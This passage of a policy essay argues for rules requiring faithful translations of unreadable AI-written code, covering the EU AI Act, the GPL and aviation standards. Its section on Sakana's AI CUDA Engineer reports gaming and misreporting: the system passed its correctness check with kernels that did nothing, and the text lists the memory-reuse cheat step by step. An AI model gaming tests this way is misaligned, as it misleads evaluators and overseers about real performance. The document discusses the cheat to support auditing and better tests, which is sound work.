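A right of inspection can be valuable even if people seldom use it. A single reader who finds a dangerous flaw can warn every user. Inspections can also deter companies from hiding things in their code. Suppose a company puts the same hidden charge into 20 of its programs, and an inspector reads a random 5% of all programs. The chance that the inspector misses all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the inspector recognises the charge in any program that contains it, the company has about a 64% chance of being caught.

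Deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and rare inspections will miss most of them. The right to request a translation is also of little use if nobody has the skill to use it. In a programming course with 700 students, described at the educators' workshop, an instructor graded written reports and videos instead of code. When she later looked at the code, she immediately saw that it didn't meet the specification, but she doubted that her teaching assistants could have seen this without considerable training.

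One educator designed a course on reading code because she expected the skill to remain useful. Six months later, after spending a week having one model write code and another review it without any person reading it, she no longer believed it would. If many people reach the same conclusion, a formal right to translation could become less useful in practice as the number of competent auditors shrinks.

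### What readability costs

Keeping code readable can use more tokens, make programs slower and take up people's time. The increase in tokens is small, and speed matters mainly in the parts of a program that run constantly.

AI systems could often make ordinary programs both more readable and easier for agents to process. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, reports that agents commonly write two to three times as much code as necessary. They repeat expressions, reinvent existing functions and let files grow beyond 10,000 lines. Wang and Barr say that readable code tends to be more compact and leaves agents with less distracting text to process.

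Simplifying code takes effort, however. In one session described on John D. Cook's blog, an agent wrote a few hundred lines in half an hour, but getting it to shorten and simplify them took another four hours. These are one developer's experiences, mostly with Python, and better instructions have helped.

AI systems might also benefit from well-structured code. ploeh blog's *Does code quality still matter* (2026) asks whether programs in a hypothetical language only for AI would build up technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder). The author doesn't know but finds it conceivable. Even machine code involves choices, such as whether to reuse a register or take a second one for the next operation. If bad choices made later work harder for an AI system, it would have a reason to keep its code orderly, though not necessarily readable to people.

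Translation on request would limit the work to programs that someone asks about. If each translation and proof took seven to 40 hours, as in the smart contract study, and auditors asked about one program in a hundred, the work would average between four and 24 minutes per program, counting those nobody asked about. Programs without source code would probably take longer. The AI system would still have to record names and purposes for every program, because nobody knows in advance which ones an auditor will choose.

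### What outsiders found in Sakana's code

People who read code sometimes find problems that tests miss. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write faster CUDA kernels. These are small programs for GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation for AI. The company said its kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. Lange and colleagues at Sakana published the kernels with their report and described the collection as verified.

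Clark reports in *Import AI 401* (2025) that an outside user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had avoided the correctness check. Others tried and failed to reproduce the speed gains. Sakana then confirmed that its system had "found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a cheat of this kind can work. Suppose a kernel has to square the numbers 2, 3 and 4:

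1. The test program runs a trusted version, which writes 4, 9, 16 into a region of memory.
2. It then runs the new kernel, which does nothing.
3. It looks for the new kernel's answer in the same region, where it finds the 4, 9, 16 that the trusted version left behind.
4. The numbers are right, so the kernel passes.

A kernel that does nothing finishes almost immediately, so the test program records an enormous speedup. Someone who reads the kernel can see that it never multiplies anything.

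A better test could also have caught this cheat, for example by overwriting the region before each run. Sakana later developed a stricter set of tests, which it presents in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. But the Stanford researchers found that after they fix known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect. Someone reading the code may recognise a trick that nobody anticipated when writing the tests.

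The Sakana kernels were source code, so the outsiders could read them without a translation. If the kernels had been unreadable, a faithful translation would have shown a function that does no calculation. An inaccurate translation by a language model might have hidden the cheat by adding the missing multiplication. The outsiders could examine the kernels only because Sakana had published them, so a rule that let only regulators request a translation might not have exposed the problem.

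### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already requires some companies to explain their systems or show regulators their code, but it covers AI systems rather than all software that AI writes. According to *Recital 12*, an AI system can infer outputs, such as predictions or decisions, from its inputs, and the definition should not cover systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons".

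An AI-written payroll program is hard to classify under the EU's AI Act because it only follows fixed rules, but people did not define all of them. The act probably doesn't cover it, because the Commission's guidelines exclude programs that carry out predefined operations without learning, reasoning or modelling, as Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* explains. The act does cover a neural network that scores loan applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, along with sorting job applications and controlling safety in transport.

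For high-risk systems, the most relevant provisions are *Annex IV* on documentation, *Article 14* on human oversight and *Article 74* on regulators' access.

| Provision | What it requires | Would an unreadable program with a translator comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV | Documents that describe the system's general logic, its architecture and the reasons for key design choices | Not without separate documents, because a translator can't recover the reasons |
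| Article 14 | People can monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Yes, if they have suitable tools, since the article does not mention code |
| Article 74 | Regulators can see the source code in some cases | Unclear, because the article doesn't say what counts as source code |

Access to source code under Article 74 is a last resort. A regulator must give reasons and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the company's data and documents, or found them insufficient. If an AI system had written machine code directly, the company could argue that those bytes were the only source code that ever existed, and the regulator would learn little from them.

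These requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the requirements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law came into force on 27 July 2026 and also simplifies the documents that smaller companies must provide.

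The Commission has wider powers over general-purpose models, such as large language models. It can evaluate them under *Article 92* and request access that includes source code. Detailed rules from July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, add access to model weights and the computers that run the model, and any other access that the company's employees have. The company must not impose technical constraints that seriously impede the evaluation. A company that handed over unreadable code but withheld its translator might break this rule. However, the rule covers the models, not the programs they write for customers.

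### Free software and aircraft

The GNU General Public License, or GPL, is a widely used free software licence. Anyone who distributes a GPL program as a binary must also make its source code available to the recipients. The licence defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it".

This definition prevents a company from editing a readable version and giving everyone else an obscured one. Supplying a translator would not meet the definition, because the translator's output would not be the form the company's developers prefer to edit.

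It is less clear what the GPL counts as source code when an AI system maintains a program in an unreadable form. That form might be the preferred one for making modifications, since the developer's tools modify it and the licence doesn't require that a person be able to read it. If the developer instead edits a specification and has an AI system regenerate everything else, the specification might count as source code. In either case, a translation that nobody uses for editing probably wouldn't satisfy the licence on its own. The GPL therefore guarantees that recipients get the form the developer works from, but not that they can understand it.

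Aviation has stricter requirements. DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the US organisation RTCA, explains how to show that aircraft software is fit for certification. The effort required depends on what could happen if the software failed. At the more critical levels, developers must trace each requirement through more detailed requirements to the source code, and back. This allows them to check that the code meets every requirement and includes nothing that wasn't asked for.

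A decompiler can turn the nine bytes that multiply by 12 into `return a * 12;`, but it cannot determine which requirement the line fulfils, or whether any requirement called for it. Someone has to record this during development, or reconstruct it later and justify the result. An unreadable program with a translator would therefore not meet the standard unless it also came with links between its code and the requirements.

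The translator would need approval too. DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool if it replaces a required check and nobody verifies its output. Qualification would be difficult for a language model whose answers vary. The developers could instead verify the translation, adopt it as their source code and compile the aircraft's software from it, but then the program would be readable from the start.

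Aviation is also an exception to the claim that nobody examines compiler output. For the most critical software, developers must separately verify any machine code the compiler adds that does not correspond directly to the source code.

### The terms of a workable requirement

A rule on translation could set different terms for different uses. The deadlines in this example are only illustrations.

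| Use | Who may ask | Deadline | Check on the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and one-off scripts | nobody | none | none |
| Payroll and credit scoring | regulators, independent auditors and approved researchers | 30 days, or two days after a serious incident | many generated inputs, and proofs for the main calculations |
| Flight control and medical devices | the authority that certifies the product | before release | a byte match or a proof for all critical parts |

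The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is a reasonable starting point, but the rule should depend on what a program does, not on whether it counts as an AI system. Otherwise, the rule might not cover AI-written payroll software. Code that only controls a program's appearance could be exempt if it cannot access private data or change anything important.

Companies will want to protect their trade secrets, so not everyone can see every translation. A translation rule could borrow a procedure from the Commission's 2026 regulation, which lets named outside experts read unredacted documents in proceedings over fines if they agree to strict terms of disclosure. Researchers could examine translated programs on similar terms, and they should be free to report dangerous flaws. Someone refused a loan may not need the whole program, but could receive an explanation of the decision that an auditor has compared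 with the translation.

A deadline for translating code is useful only if the version in question still exists. A bank might refuse a loan in March, replace its program in May, and receive the applicant's complaint in June. The bank would have to keep an exact copy of every version it used, along with the names and reasons the AI system recorded while writing it. If a failure could kill someone, the translation should be ready before anyone uses the program.

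The rule also has to define what counts as a faithful translation. The company should not choose all the tests, and the AI system that writes the program should not see them in advance, since it might learn to exploit them, as Sakana's system did. The rule could also require the translator to mark anything it could not recover with a placeholder, and require the company to test readability by giving an outsider a timed set of questions.

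The translator should be independent of the author. When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, it considers whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with the company, and whether they have had contracts with it in at least the previous 12 months. A translation rule could use the same criteria, and should also exclude the AI model that wrote the program and closely related models, which might make the same mistakes. The translator should work from the program first, consult the author's explanation only afterwards, and mark any names it takes from that explanation.

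If there is a byte match or a proof, independence matters mainly for the names and comments.

Finally, the rule has to specify what happens if no translation passes. A regulator could require the company to return to the last version that had an acceptable translation, or to stop using the program for that purpose. Without such a consequence, a company could keep running a program that nobody outside the company understands and report that translation was too difficult.
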